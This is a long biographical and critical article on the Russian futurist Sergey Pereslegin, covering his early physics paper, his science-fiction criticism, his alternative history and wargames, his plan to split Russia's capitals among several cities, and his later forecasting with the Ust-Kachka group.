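# Sergey Pereslegin: physicist, science-fiction critic, wargamer and Russian futurist

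## Physics, science-fiction criticism, military history and wargames

Sergey Pereslegin is a Russian futurist from St. Petersburg. He became known as a critic of Soviet science fiction, later wrote about the Second World War, and since 2000 has led research groups that write about Russia's possible futures. RIA Media Bank, a Russian news-photo archive, captions him as a futurologist, physicist, sociologist, military historian and theoretician of science fiction. In a 2010 article on Pereslegin's ideas for the Russian state, *Разделение властей и пространственное развитие России*, the political scientist Kuznetsov calls him a literary critic, publicist, theorist of science fiction and alternative history, and "socionist", a follower of a personality typology with little standing in academic psychology.

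Reviewing novels is more like advising on strategy than it sounds. A science-fiction critic has to ask whether an invented world is consistent, what rules govern it, and what would follow if one of them changed. Counterfactual historians ask that last kind of question about military campaigns, and planners ask it about the next twenty years.

An alternative history describes what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. A wargame simulates a conflict under set rules, so that players can try decisions other than the historical ones. A scenario is a reasoned account of one way events could go, and planners write several so that they can test a decision against each. Only the reader's disbelief restrains the writer of an alternative history, whereas a wargame has rules and usually an opponent who wants to win. A scenario about the future can eventually be compared with what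 happened, if its author includes dates.

### A physics paper from 1984

The earliest dated trace of Pereslegin's career is probably a ten-page paper on a well-known model in field theory, Pereslegin and Franke (1984), *Hamiltonian structure of the nonlinear sigma model in light front coordinates*, which the journal received in July 1983. The author index, Math-Net.Ru's *Pereslegin, S B*, gives only initials and lists only this paper, so identifying its author as the later futurist is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because the surname is rare, the initials match, the RIA caption includes the word "physicist", and the co-author, V. A. Franke, worked in Pereslegin's city. Franke, Novozhilov and colleagues (1998) signed a review of the same branch of physics from St. Petersburg State University. Kuznetsov's biographical note mentions neither a degree nor any early job, so the paper is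 also the best evidence of Pereslegin's physics training.

The nonlinear sigma model describes a field whose value at every point is an arrow of fixed length. In the version that Pereslegin and Franke studied, the arrow has three components, so its tip always lies on a sphere. They wrote the model in light-front coordinates, which replace time *t* and position *x* with *t* + *x* and *t* − *x*, the two directions in which light can travel along a line. One of the two serves as time. This simplifies many equations, but momentum is no longer an independent quantity. At each point it is the slope of the field along the other light direction.

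That matters because the usual method of computing how a system evolves, the Poisson bracket, assumes that positions and momenta can vary freely. When they can't, physicists use a corrected bracket devised by Paul Dirac. Obtaining it here requires inverting an operator that contains a derivative. Inverting a derivative means integrating, which leaves a constant undetermined. Pereslegin and Franke determined it using the Jacobi identity, {A,{B,C}} + {B,{C,A}} + {C,{A,B}} = 0, which any valid bracket must satisfy. They found that the identity holds only for a nontrivial choice of how the field behaves at the edges of space.

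In 1998 Das studied the same problem for arrows with any number of components in *Lightfront Hamiltonian Structures for the Nonlinear Sigma Model*. He found that the first part of the 1984 paper has essentially the right structure, and he credits it with a term that he derived differently, from fields that change sign between one end of space and the other. He also found that the second part inverts a matrix wrongly, so the resulting brackets violate the model's own constraints, and that it includes a free parameter that the boundary conditions do not allow. If the young physicist was Pereslegin, he had partly solved a real problem. Five later papers cite the result.

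Pereslegin's physics background shows in his books, if at all, as a taste for physical analogy. Kuznetsov picks out a passage in which St. Petersburg and Moscow work together like the two halves of a push-pull radio circuit.

### Boris Strugatsky's seminar and the criticism

Kuznetsov's note lists Pereslegin as a participant in the Leningrad seminar of Boris Strugatsky, the younger of two brothers who wrote the most widely read science fiction in the Soviet Union. Von Geldern's *Strugatsky Brothers* describes their early novels as celebrating science in a way that suited Soviet rationalism, and their later ones, with their psychological depth and isolated heroes, as social criticism. The authorities had distrusted the genre since Stalin's day. Younger authors brought manuscripts to the seminar, and the other participants criticized them in detail. It was also one of the few places where people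 could argue about the direction of Soviet society while ostensibly discussing other planets. This may partly explain why a critic from the seminar might later feel qualified to comment on the real future.

Pereslegin's book of criticism, *Eye of the Typhoon: The Last Decade of Soviet Science Fiction*, won the Wanderer prize in 1996, by Kuznetsov's account. The prize deserves some weight, but there were many others. Goganova, in *Литературные премии по фантастике*, a bibliography from the Russian State Library, counts several dozen new Russian science-fiction prizes in the early 1990s alone. The bibliography also describes how publishing changed after the last Soviet decade. Dozens of new publishers opened, print runs multiplied, and fantasy and alternative history displaced the older themes of space wars, cyborgs and the distant future.

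In 1999 the magazine *Esli* ("If") printed Pereslegin's survey of Russian fantastic prose in the 1990s, titled "The Crisis of Overconsumption, or Two Boots Equal One". The first half of the title plays on the Marxist phrase about crises of overproduction. By then he was also writing the forewords and afterwords for "Worlds of the Strugatsky Brothers", a collected edition of the novels published by AST and Terra Fantastica.

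Goganova's lists show how his peers rated this work. The ABS Prize, which takes its name from the initials of Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, has a category for criticism and essays, and Pereslegin reached its shortlist in each of the first four years without once winning:

| Year | Pereslegin's shortlisted work | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Forewords and afterwords to "Worlds of the Strugatsky Brothers" | V. Revich, a monograph on science fiction and the fate of the country |
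| 2000 | "The Crisis of Overconsumption" | Kir Bulychev, memoirs |
| 2001 | "From the Opening to the Middlegame" | A. Britikov, a monograph on the history and theory of the genre |
| 2002 | A study of "the results of the Third World War", in *Pacific Premiere* | A. Lazarchuk and P. Lelik, "The Golem Wants to Live" |

The jury gave Pereslegin significant recognition by treating the front and back matter of somebody else's novels as a work in its own right. But he had attended Boris Strugatsky's seminar and annotated his books, and Strugatsky chose the jury every year, though he did not sit on it. The shortlists are therefore good evidence of Pereslegin's standing inside a St. Petersburg literary circle, but weak evidence of anything beyond it. The subjects of his entries also shifted, with the first two about literature, the third taking its title from chess, and the fourth about war. He does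 not appear on the prize's lists after 2002, at least up to 2007, where Goganova's bibliography stops.

### The war books

According to Kuznetsov, Pereslegin compiled and edited the book series "Military-Historical Library" and wrote its commentaries. Commentary on military classics lends itself to counterfactuals, since the annotator can stop the narrative at any point and ask what else the general could have done. Pereslegin later co-wrote *Pacific Premiere* (2001), on the war in the Pacific, with Elena Pereslegina, and published *A New History of the Second World War* in 2009.

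As Pereslegin expanded from science fiction into strategy, he kept the same publisher and brought some science-fiction writers with him. Terra Fantastica, with AST, published the Strugatsky edition, then *Pacific Premiere*, and then a book of futurology, *New Maps of the Future, or Anti-RAND* (2009). Andrei Stolyarov, whose fiction had won the "Start" debut prize in 1990, co-wrote a chapter on the crisis of industrial society for Pereslegin's 2005 manual of strategy on the "world chessboard".

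Although *Pacific Premiere* is a book about the Pacific, the subtitle of its shortlisted text describes an unconventional study of the results of the Third World War, meaning the Cold War. Goganova lists the text as running from page 11 to page 608, which would make it nearly the entire volume. Kuznetsov reports the same idea from the 2005 book, where Pereslegin treats the Soviet collapse as defeat in a third world war and concludes that Russia had largely overcome the catastrophe by 2002 or 2003.

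The label has some merit. The two blocs competed through arms, allies and theatres of operation, and one of them lost its alliance and a good deal of territory. Someone who knows how to analyse a campaign can then ask when the losing side could still have won, which is more useful than asking who was to blame. But using the label also means assuming part of the answer. If the Soviet Union broke up mainly because its economy stagnated and its republics wanted to leave, a campaign analyst will look for mistakes in the contest with the other bloc when the causes were domestic.

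### What a wargame adds

Wargames offer one way to test such reasoning. In a typical board game, the designer divides a map into cells, gives every unit a strength and a speed, and writes a table of possible battle results for different odds. Players command the two sides turn by turn and roll dice to choose among those results. To test whether it mattered that the reserves arrived a day late, they can bring them in a day earlier and play the battle twenty times. This gives them a rough spread of outcomes instead of the single story of an alternative history.

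Following the work of Philip Sabin, Stachura (2013) argues in *Możliwe narzędzie badania możliwości* that commercial wargames hold a great deal of historical information and arrange it into simplified working models of how events unfolded. These models are mathematically stricter than prose and impose some discipline on speculation about what might have been. Many historians remain unpersuaded, and Barnett, Citino and colleagues (2026) concede that the profession often dismisses counterfactual history as entertainment. They then describe a counter-example from the RAND Corporation, the American research institute that Pereslegin set himself against in the title of a 2009 work. Participants refight the Battle of Gettysburg (1863) with technology that an army could realistically have had there at the time. Because the designers change only one thing and keep it within the possible, that change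 is the obvious place to look for the cause of any difference in the replay. The model can still be wrong, but a critic can find the faulty rule and argue about it.

*Pereslegin Biography*, an unsigned web page on yingold.pages.dev, describes Pereslegin as the creator and host of many strategy and scenario games and training exercises. According to the page, he first worked out his alternative history of the Second World War in such games. He also played Sauron, Tolkien's dark lord, at the "Hobbit Games", an outdoor role-playing event near Samara. The page gives no titles or rules for the games he designed. Kuznetsov's note on his career covers prizes, book series and research groups but mentions no games, so these claims rest on the one unsigned page.

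### A worked example: "Diamond Roads"

The clearest example of his alternative history is "Diamond Roads", an essay in the form of a timeline. Gularyan summarises and attacks it in *Эволюция жанра альтернативной истории в российской фантастике*, a survey of the genre in Russia. According to the survey, Soviet literature had little room for alternative history, because Marxism-Leninism held that history follows laws, while the genre assumes that it could have gone otherwise. The genre did not flourish until Gorbachev was in power, and since then Russian authors have returned above all to the Civil War and the summer of 1941. Gularyan reads this as collective brooding over whether the country took the right road. Most writers look for a way to win, but Pereslegin had his country lose.

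In the essay, the Third Reich goes through a "revaluation of values" during the war, which Pereslegin links, in abstract terms, to the tactical mastery of the German forces. Germany wins, and Russia is beaten but escapes dismemberment and mass extermination. Europe then comes under a German-led Berlin Treaty Organisation. When a "Paris Spring" breaks out in 1968, Berlin wants to suppress it, but Moscow refuses to allow this, and Germany loses its leading position in the alliance.

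In the real 1968, the alliance was named after Warsaw, the spring was in Prague, and Moscow sent the tanks. Pereslegin swaps the victor and the vanquished but keeps the structure. Gularyan quotes two definitions of alternative history by the critics Sergei Zaikov and Nikolai Mukhortov, one of which is an extended "paradoxical metaphor of our world", and the essay works as such a metaphor. It lets a Russian reader see 1968 from the position of the subordinate ally, and it contains the serious idea that an empire can lose its bloc over whether to crush reform in a client state.

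It is much weaker as a claim about the war. The premise about tactics is sound, since German units in 1941 were very good at fighting, but skill in battle does not produce fuel, railways or replacements. By December 1941 the German army had stalled outside Moscow, and Germany was at war with the British Empire, the Soviet Union and the United States. The essay needs to identify a specific decision, with a person and a date, that would change this balance, and Gularyan's summary contains none.

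The evidence is against the link that "Diamond Roads" draws between tactics and values. One can make the link sound plausible by arguing that an army that wins by trusting the judgement of its junior officers gets used to people thinking for themselves, and that this habit weakens dogma. Before the invasion began, however, German planners had worked out the starvation of Soviet cities, and the high command had ordered the shooting of political commissars. The same tactically skilled army helped to carry out both policies. A designer turning "Diamond Roads" into a wargame would have to write a rule that converts battlefield skill into moderation in Berlin, and defend it against these facts.

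Andrei Lazarchuk's novel *All Those Capable of Bearing Arms*, which Gularyan discusses alongside the essay, at least includes a specific event that changes history. Hitler's aircraft explodes in 1942, Hermann Göring takes over and removes Himmler and the other worst figures, and the generals are then free to defeat the Red Army. European Russia joins the Reich, a new Russian state forms in Siberia, and its troops land in Moscow in 1991. This scenario may be no more likely, but its details can be debated. For example, Göring was in charge of the economic plundering of the occupied east, which makes him an unlikely moderate.

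Gularyan thinks both plots are too contradictory to deserve attention, except that two writers from the country that bore the brunt of the war had imagined its defeat. His first explanation is the mood of the 1990s, when Russians heard that the losers of 1945 lived better than the winners and watched a reunited Germany gain from the Soviet collapse. The critic Leonid Fishman, whom Gularyan cites, is harsher and argues that the "Hitlerophiles" of Russian science fiction want an attractive but selfish Russia that lives for itself. Polak (2024), in *Neoimperialne mity i resentymenty*, takes nearly the opposite approach to Lazarchuk's novel, placing it in a genre in which liberal democracy has become less appealing since the early 1990s, and nationalist and autocratic attitudes more so. Polak is writing about Lazarchuk, so the criticism does not automatically apply to Pereslegin. Gularyan is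 not a neutral judge, and his survey moves from these two works to a polemic against Ukraine, the Baltic states and Russian liberals that has little bearing on an essay about 1968.

Gularyan's better objection is to the method. He separates "pure" alternative history, in which the turning point has natural causes (a missing horseshoe nail, a lame horse, a lost battle), from a false kind in which outsiders such as time travellers or secret societies change events. He argues that Pereslegin chose the properties of his world in advance and then needed outside help to reach it. Pereslegin never identifies the helpers in the essay, but Gularyan concludes from its hints that they are a secret society whose members have seen so far ahead that they act as "progressors" among their contemporaries. The Strugatskys used this word for agents of an advanced civilisation who covertly speed up the development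 of a backward one.

Gularyan adds that this idea became fundamental for Pereslegin, who has kept trying to create such a group in real life, and names "Constructing the Future", the research group Pereslegin has led since 2000. If this is right, the group took its model from a novel, but Gularyan is a hostile critic and no statement from Pereslegin supports this reading.

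## Pereslegin's plan for Russia and the St. Petersburg groups behind it

"Constructing the Future" operated as a small contract think tank. According to Sungurov's *Futures research in contemporary Russia* (2015), four people founded it in St. Petersburg in 2000: Pereslegin, the publisher Nikolai Yutanov, the novelist Andrei Stolyarov, and Dmitry Ivashintsev, who had a background in engineering and cultural studies. They called it a non-governmental research organisation and gave it two tasks, long-term forecasting and research on how to manage the future. At least some of its money came from the state, since Sungurov reports contracts with many government offices, though he doesn't name the offices or give the sums.

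Sungurov calls the group's approach "very conservative" and classes it as classic geopolitics, which reasons about a state mainly from its place on the map. He says Russian officials like this style. He headed a liberal think tank in the same city, so he was hardly neutral, but the description fits Pereslegin's 2005 book well. Sungurov's survey also covers scenarios written in 2008 by the foundation INDEM, under Georgy Satarov, a former adviser to Boris Yeltsin. Their titles, such as "Smart Russia", "Tiananmen" and "Revolution", suggest a concern with who will hold power and how, while Pereslegin mostly takes the rulers as given and considers where their offices should be.

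He went on to head the St. Petersburg School of Scenario-making from 2003 and the Knowledge Reactor from 2007. Kuznetsov gives these dates but credits neither group with a particular report or client, so it is hard to tell how their work differed from Pereslegin's own writing. The books are firmer evidence. *Teach Yourself to Play on the World Chessboard* came out in 2005, when the first two groups existed. Yutanov, who also ran Terra Fantastica, joined Stolyarov as a co-author of its ninth chapter, which contains the proposals for new institutions and laws.

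### Development phases and the phase barrier

Pereslegin divides the history of civilisation into long development phases, defined by how people mainly produce what they live on. The first three are hunting and gathering, farming, and industry. The next is to be "cognitive", with knowledge as the main product. To reach it, a society has to pass through a crisis he calls the phase barrier, in which the old institutions work worse and worse and the ones the next phase needs don't exist yet. In the 2005 book, he and his co-authors warn that Russia could fail at the barrier and suffer "catastrophic destruction" and a neo-feudal order. They offer their programme of innovation as the way through.

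There is a decent argument for taking the theory seriously. The countries that industrialised early came to dominate most of the others, and if a change of that size is coming again, arriving late could harm Russia far more than a recession would. That would justify drastic plans. But two earlier transitions are weak evidence for a law, especially when farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took about two centuries. The theory also needs some measurement that would distinguish a phase barrier from an ordinary slump. Without one, a believer can call any bad decade the barrier, and Kuznetsov's account of the book includes none.

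### Technological orders and the Leibniz limit

Two later articles extend the theory. Both appeared between 2018 and 2021 in the magazine *Economic Strategies*.

The first deals with technological orders, each of which is the set of technologies, materials and energy sources that dominates an economy for some decades. Russian economists, notably Sergei Glazyev, developed the idea from Nikolai Kondratiev's long economic waves. By the usual count, oil and the motor car defined the fourth order, microelectronics defined the fifth, and the sixth is now beginning with biotechnology and nanotechnology. Sungurov notes that in the 1990s long waves appealed mainly to opponents of Yegor Gaidar's market reforms. Glazyev and Pereslegin also wrote *Building a Model for Forecasting the Exchange Rate* (2022–2023) with three others.

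In "Technological Order VI", Pereslegin groups technological orders and development phases with the Marxist "socio-economic formation", because each divides history into successive stages according to how people produce things. He argues that such a scheme is Marxist philosophy of history when applied to the past, but becomes politics, a struggle over markets and very probably war when applied to the future, because it then points to new resources and a new geography of conflict.

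This is unusually candid for a forecaster. Anyone who announces the sixth order is also telling a government what to fund and whom to expect as an enemy. The sixth order and the phase barrier are similar ideas, but the difference between them matters for policy. Countries can miss one technological order and catch the next. South Korea was poor and mostly rural when the car industry was already old, but it became a leader in electronics. Russia can likewise be late to the sixth order and recover, unless that order marks the phase barrier. Much of the urgency in Pereslegin's programme depends on whether it does.

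The other article, "Cognitive Limits of Scientific Thinking", argues that science in the tradition of Francis Bacon faces at least two limits as it develops. One, which Pereslegin calls the Leibniz limit, is that human thinking has too few dimensions to accommodate all scientific knowledge. The name recalls Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), often described as one of the last people to master nearly all the learning of his time. The worry is reasonable, because a connection between two distant fields is easy to miss when nobody knows both. Still, science has never required one person to know everything. Chemists use physical constants that they haven't measured, and good theories compress knowledge, as Maxwell's equations did when they replaced a collection of separate laws about electricity and magnetism. To show that there is a limit, Pereslegin would have to show that knowledge is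 growing faster than people can compress it and divide it up.

The other limit is an internal paradox in the scientific paradigm and its hidden lack of foundation. Hume's problem of induction would fit this description, since past experiments can't prove, without circular reasoning, that future ones will agree with them. But philosophers have known about that problem since the eighteenth century, and it has not slowed scientific research.

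Pereslegin looks for a way around these limits in *The Problem of Strategizing Scientific Research Development*, where he sorts scientific work by who can do it. Machines can take over surveys, which are problems that can be solved by processing large amounts of data. Humans keep research proper, which creates something without obvious predecessors. He places the search for a different kind of science, "post-Baconian cognition", beyond both. He wrote that the artificial intelligence of the day could not do research proper. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that people had been unable to prove for decades, so this boundary has not held. This also weakens the Leibniz limit, at least as a limit on science, because that limit concerns the capacity of a human mind.

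### Why Russia should have several capitals

The base scenario of the 2005 book runs from 2004 to 2020. Pereslegin reads Russia's twentieth century as a series of attempts, by elites and their opponents, to make up for a shortage of infrastructure and trained people. In his view, the first task still open is to decide which part of the state is responsible for what, which he says even Peter the Great failed to do. He also considers the country too large for its population, industry and transport.

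His remedy is for a very large state to separate its powers geographically, placing them in different capitals. Each capital would attract money, information and skilled people, and competition between them would free resources for developing the country anew. His precedent is Peter the Great's founding of St. Petersburg during the Northern War (1700–1721), when the new city drove development and Moscow preserved tradition.

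Kuznetsov rightly finds the justification minimal. States usually separate powers so that each can check the others, which doesn't require the powers to be physically far apart.

The diagnosis is much stronger than the argument for the remedy. Rossman (2014), in *В поисках Четвертого Рима*, a book on the Russian debate about moving the capital, cites figures showing that towns lie 8 to 15 kilometres apart in Europe, 45 to 75 in European Russia, about 150 in the Urals and about 500 in Siberia. Russia also lacks big cities below Moscow. Under Zipf's law, which holds in many countries, the city of rank *r* has roughly 1/*r* of the population of the largest. Moscow had a little over ten million people in 2002, so the next four cities should have had about 5.2, 3.5, 2.6 and 2.1 million. St. Petersburg came close with 4.7 million, but no other city reached 1.5 million.

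However, Rossman's explanation of this pattern is a problem for Pereslegin. Russia lives largely on raw-material exports, and the centre distributes the income, so regional politicians gain more by pleasing the centre than by building up their own economies. Moving a ministry would bring a different city closer to the money, but the centre would still distribute it.

### Who was to go where

| Power | Seat in the 2005 plan | Seat in 2020 |
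|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Moscow | Moscow |
| Government | Kazan | Moscow |
| Central bank | St. Petersburg | Moscow |
| President and security ministries | Vladivostok | Moscow |
| Courts | No preference | Constitutional Court in St. Petersburg, Supreme Court in Moscow |

Pereslegin would keep parliament in Moscow because he sees it as the guardian of tradition, the body that links the elite to the voters and the metropolis to the provinces.

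Pereslegin would move the government to the Volga and the Urals, a region with nine cities of about a million people or more, growing migration, and transport corridors running north–south and east–west. Russian statehood also meets Islamic civilisation there, which he sees as a source of both instability and energy. He picks Kazan because it is still remembered as the capital of an independent state, the khanate that Ivan the Terrible conquered in 1552. With the government there, separatists would face opposition from business and the largest bureaucracies. Kazan would also serve a southern strategy of new transport routes, including one ring around the Caspian and another through western Asia.

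Pereslegin wants the central bank to have the seat closest to the European Union, so that it can shape Russia's dealings with an expanding bloc. He regrets that Warsaw is unavailable. He seems to expect the bank to do the work of an embassy. This is probably the weakest of the moves, because being a few hundred kilometres nearer to Brussels doesn't help a central bank set interest rates or supervise banks.

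The president's move is the most ambitious. Pereslegin expected the main lines of international conflict to shift east, so he wanted the president's main residence and the security ministries on the Pacific for the next 50 to 75 years. He described a complex of buildings on the shore at Vladivostok and the development of Russky Island, which would make the strait between the island and the mainland the centre of the city. Sakhalin would supply oil, gas and coal, and would be the start of a tourist route through Tokyo, Pyongyang and Beijing on which travellers could see the whole range of modern political systems.

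South Africa shows that a state can function with its president, parliament and highest courts in different cities. But Pretoria and Cape Town share a time zone, while Vladivostok is seven hours ahead of Moscow and Kazan. If everyone worked from nine to six, the president's staff could reach parliament or the cabinet for only two hours a day.

Pereslegin assigned the courts no city because he thought they were too undeveloped for their location to matter. He expected their influence to grow, though, and gave them the future task of turning Russia into a post-industrial state.

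### The Strategic Administration and the project-based Duma

In the ninth chapter, Pereslegin, Stolyarov and Yutanov propose a "Strategic Administration" with "real power" over innovation policy. It would decide which innovations the state should support, how to use them and how to pay for them. They surround it with an Innovation Bank, a Patent Bank, a standards bureau and a Federal Innovation Corporation. They would merge patent law and copyright into a single "innovation law" with its own court. Inventors could register innovations free of duty if they first brought them to the Russian market. Another law would stop companies from buying up patents to block their use.

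That last proposal addresses a real abuse, and Russia could adopt it without the rest. The changes to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, go much further. The Duma would work in "project mode", following the Strategic Administration's priorities and approving projects that could outlast its term. Each project would have a special legal status for its entire planned life. The authors argue that the cabinet and the president's staff are already learning to work with scenarios, and that the legislature will lose its influence over events and money unless it learns to think in projects.

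This has some merit, because a bridge or a reactor can take longer to build than a Duma's term lasts, and a parliament that reopens the budget every year can ruin such projects. Many countries let parliaments commit money several years ahead, but they usually also let the next parliament cancel the commitment. The special status would weaken that power.

### Kuznetsov's objections and concessions

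Kuznetsov's objection about parliament seems the most damaging. Voters elect parties with current interests, but a project-based Duma would mostly approve long-term plans drawn up by the government and the president's staff. Voters would have little or no representation in the most important decisions. Writing each project into law would also make mistakes hard to correct, and parliamentary oversight would become less effective and perhaps impossible.

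He also points out a contradiction. The authors promise strict observance of the constitution, then a page later propose to change how the Duma works through a "Law on Russian Project-Making". He may be a little hard on them, since an ordinary law is not a constitutional amendment. But the next Duma could repeal an ordinary law, so to bind later parliaments the authors would need the constitutional change they say they are avoiding.

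The Strategic Administration raises a similar problem. Article 10 of the constitution divides state power into legislative, executive and judicial branches, but the authors describe the Administration as an independent branch. Its powers are broad and vague, and it would answer only to the head of state. Kuznetsov asks what would make it accountable or guard against authoritarian rule, and finds no answer in the proposal.

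Kuznetsov concedes, though, that the existing Presidential Administration does more than support the president's work, which is its only role on paper. It starts large national programmes and deals daily with parliament, the courts and the regions. Pereslegin's new branch would largely write this arrangement into law, and Kuznetsov accepts that it could save time on big investments. Special laws for the 2014 Sochi Olympics and the 2012 Asia-Pacific summit in Vladivostok had already fixed the main costs of large projects for several years. But he thinks the arrangement also reduces public debate and biases expert advice, because the same office commissions the studies and judges them. "Constructing the Future", with its government contracts, had the same problem.

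Kuznetsov and Pereslegin disagree about separatism. Kuznetsov argues that, given Russia's poor transport links and bureaucratic habits, having several capitals could strengthen the regions' pull away from the centre and break up the economy. Pereslegin had already answered this in the book five years earlier, arguing that if the government moved to Kazan, the people with the most to lose from secession would live there. Rossman's comparison of countries that moved their capitals gives Pereslegin's argument some support. He finds that democracies get the best results, because they seek compromise and wide public backing, but that less democratic states can still achieve narrower aims such as holding on to territory.

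Kazan might well have become more loyal. The greater danger is that the capitals would quarrel with each other. When Yeltsin and the parliament fought in the autumn of 1993, they were within a few kilometres of each other in Moscow. If the army's leadership had been in Vladivostok and parliament in Moscow, each side would have had its own city and regional elite.

### The scenario's end date

The scenario's period ended in 2020 with nearly everyone still in Moscow. The Bank of Russia (2019), for example, gave its address as 12 Neglinnaya Street, Moscow. Pereslegin was recommending the moves rather than forecasting them, so he wasn't proved wrong when the government ignored his advice. The claim that rival capitals would release new resources therefore remains untested.

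The Constitutional Court moved to St. Petersburg in 2008. Kuznetsov sees this as a partial step towards having several capitals and a way to support the city, and reports that many observers also saw it as a way to increase political influence over the court. Pereslegin deserves little credit for the move, since he had said that the location of the courts didn't matter. The move does give some idea of how hard relocation is, even for a single court with nineteen judges. Press reports cited by Kuznetsov say that the court lost staff and that employees put off moving until the last moment.

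The state did part of what Pereslegin wanted in the Far East. For the 2012 summit it built a bridge to Russky Island and a university campus there, and in 2018 Vladivostok became the administrative centre of the Far Eastern Federal District. But the president and the security ministries did not move there, and the surrounding region kept losing people. Others had similar ideas, so the building work is poor evidence that anyone in government was following Pereslegin's book. In 2012 Sergei Karaganov, a dean at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, proposed three capitals, with Vladivostok as the economic one, according to the Foreign Policy Association.

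The constitutional amendments of 2020 come closer to his design. They allow individual federal bodies to be permanently based outside Moscow. They also give constitutional status to the State Council, which the president forms and which helps set the country's priorities. Neither change created a new branch of power, but the amendments make it legally easier for a Russian government to have several capitals.

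Pereslegin's actual predictions did worse. He expected the main lines of conflict to move to the Pacific. Russia's trade did turn towards China, but its wars and worst diplomatic crises between 2004 and 2020 were over Georgia, Ukraine and Syria. He also expected the courts to gain influence, but the 2020 constitutional amendments let the president start the removal of Constitutional Court judges. Neither prediction had a 2020 deadline, however. The president was to stay in Vladivostok for up to 75 years, and the rise of the courts had no date, so a defender can still say it is too early to judge.

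### The other books on the future

Pereslegin's *Myths of Chernobyl* (2006) disputes popular beliefs about the 1986 reactor accident. His article "'Nation State': A Crisis of Management", published the same year, argues that the nation state is losing its ability to govern. *Sociopictographic Analysis, 1900–2050* (2009) uses a method of representing societies in diagrams to examine a century of history and the four decades to come. *New Maps of the Future, or Anti-RAND* (2009) argues for drawing one's own maps of the future instead of borrowing them from American strategists.

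The transport routes may have lasted better than any other part of the 2005 plan. In 2015 Pereslegin co-wrote *СТЕК*, a book by some thirty authors on a system of transport corridors across Eurasia.

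## Forecasting sessions, articles and lectures since 2018

In 2005 Pereslegin wanted a ring of transport routes around the Caspian to serve a government in Kazan. He edits forecasts for Ust-Kachka, a group of experts that shares its name with a spa village near Perm. By the early 2020s, the ring had become the basis of a future bloc with Iran in these forecasts. Some twenty or thirty people give talks at the group's annual session, and the editors turn them into a forecast for the world and for Russia.

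Two volumes set out the results. *Краткие материалы экспертного сообщества «Усть-Качка» за 2020-2022 гг* (2023) covers the sessions from 2020 to 2022, and *Краткие тезисы стратегической сессии «Усть-Качка 2023»* (2023) covers a session in Petrozavodsk in June 2023. Both are by Dmitry Zolotarev, Pereslegin and V. G. Bylinkina, with Zolotarev and Pereslegin as general editors and Bylinkina as technical editor. They share the copyright, so Pereslegin is responsible for the text as a whole, but few individual sentences are certainly his.

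The first volume had a print run of 150 copies and the second had 100, and their readers were probably clients. For the first seven years, the clients were state bodies preparing budgets, according to Zolotarev and colleagues. Defence companies commissioned three later forecasts, and a group of firms supplying the war in Ukraine paid for the 2023 forecast.

### How Ust-Kachka builds a forecast

The method, called PEST(M), took its present form in 2012. The experts start with a table with rows for the world, the country and the region, and columns for politics, economy, society and technology. In each of the twelve cells they look for qualitative changes, such as a new type of state or weapon, and leave quantitative ones to ordinary long-term forecasting.

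Zolotarev (2026), in *Макрорегиональный мир и Россия*, explains the difference with a tale about London in 1911. Mathematicians asked to look thirty years ahead predict a carriage for every second Londoner and half a yard of manure in the streets, but miss the world war, the fall of the empires, the tank and the aeroplane. The tale is a little unfair to people who follow trends, because London's main bus company retired its last horse bus that year. Still, no one could have predicted the fall of the Romanovs from traffic statistics.

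The M stands for "multitrend", the one trend that governs all the others for a period. The group expects four multitrends in a fixed order. In the first, geopolitics, blocs fight for territory and resources. They then compete over ideas and ways of life (geoculture), sell advanced goods at high prices to weaker regions (geoeconomics), and control those regions through debt and currency (geofinance). Zolotarev places the present in the first period.

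Next the experts look for moments when a government has to decide. Business planners often pick two uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and get a two-by-two table of four scenarios. Ust-Kachka's experts object to limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes, and try to construct a third scenario that neither side had proposed. They call the moment of decision a trifurcation point, adapting "bifurcation", the mathematical term for a point where a system's behaviour splits. Zolotarev and colleagues admit in a footnote that the third scenario only sometimes works out. Zolotarev returns to "bifurcation" in his 2026 article.

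The last step turns the forecast into a plan. The experts choose a final goal, divide it into three levels of smaller goals, and make one named person responsible for each. Then, working from the bottom up, they check what regions and companies can deliver over four five-year terms. They consider a concept empty unless it generates strategies and projects. Their example of an empty concept is the belief that a living alien computer in the Altai mountains directs human development, since all anyone can do about it is wait.

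### A third scenario, borrowed from the Strugatskys

In the 2023 session, Zolotarev and colleagues describe Russian politics as a quarrel between people who want the Soviet Union back and people who want the Romanov empire back. They argue that neither is possible and that in Russia images of the past always lose to images of the future. As a third scenario, they offer "Noon, 22nd Century", the name of the future in the Strugatsky brothers' early fiction. Russians would live in cottage settlements spread across the country, work partly in virtual reality, and get what they need from delivery drones, 3D printers and robot factories.

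The attraction is mainly demographic. The editors offer a single anecdote, about a defence company that moved its best young specialists to a cottage settlement to invent new products. The director complained that they were having children instead.

They also admit that the energy supply couldn't support this life everywhere. It would be for the core of a Russian bloc, and other regions would supply the core with raw materials. This departs greatly from the Strugatskys, whose Noon belonged to all of humanity.

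Pereslegin's own contribution is easier to identify in the theory of a "Russian cultural code". In 2021 he and S. Yu. Shilov proposed that Russians think, then act, and then talk with those who acted as they did, whereas Americans think, talk and then act. The group concludes that closed clubs, which in its view settle policy in the United States, can't work in Russia. Supporting this would require a comparison of real decisions in both countries, which the volumes don't contain. Ust-Kachka is itself a club in which people talk before anyone acts. The editors explain this by counting the talk as part of the thinking stage, which removes most of the difference between the two sequences.

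### Three to five blocs

The central forecast is that the single global market will break up into macroregions. Three to five of the twelve zones that might form a macroregion will succeed. The rest will become a periphery or "grey lands", giving up minerals and skilled people in exchange for goods they can't make. A successful macroregion needs modern armed forces with nuclear weapons, its own food, energy and industry, and a culture that others want to join.

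The idea has some merit, since sanctions, export controls and the pandemic have all made governments worry about goods they can't make at home. Zolotarev and colleagues also admit that the Soviet Union was self-sufficient and Russia isn't, so they propose an alliance with Iran and, later, a third centre in Central Asia. They would build the bloc outward from Russian nuclear power stations abroad, each with a military base, a data centre and a school beside it. Russia does sell nuclear power stations abroad, so the plan starts from a real strength.

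The number of blocs is harder to defend. In the 2020–2022 volume, the editors thought that China had apparently already chosen turbulence over building its own hegemony, and that India was unlikely to form a macroregion. In August 2026, Zolotarev named China, India and possibly Russia as the three blocs that could emerge in Eurasia. The total is still three to five, although it should probably have changed with the candidates if it came from an analysis of them.

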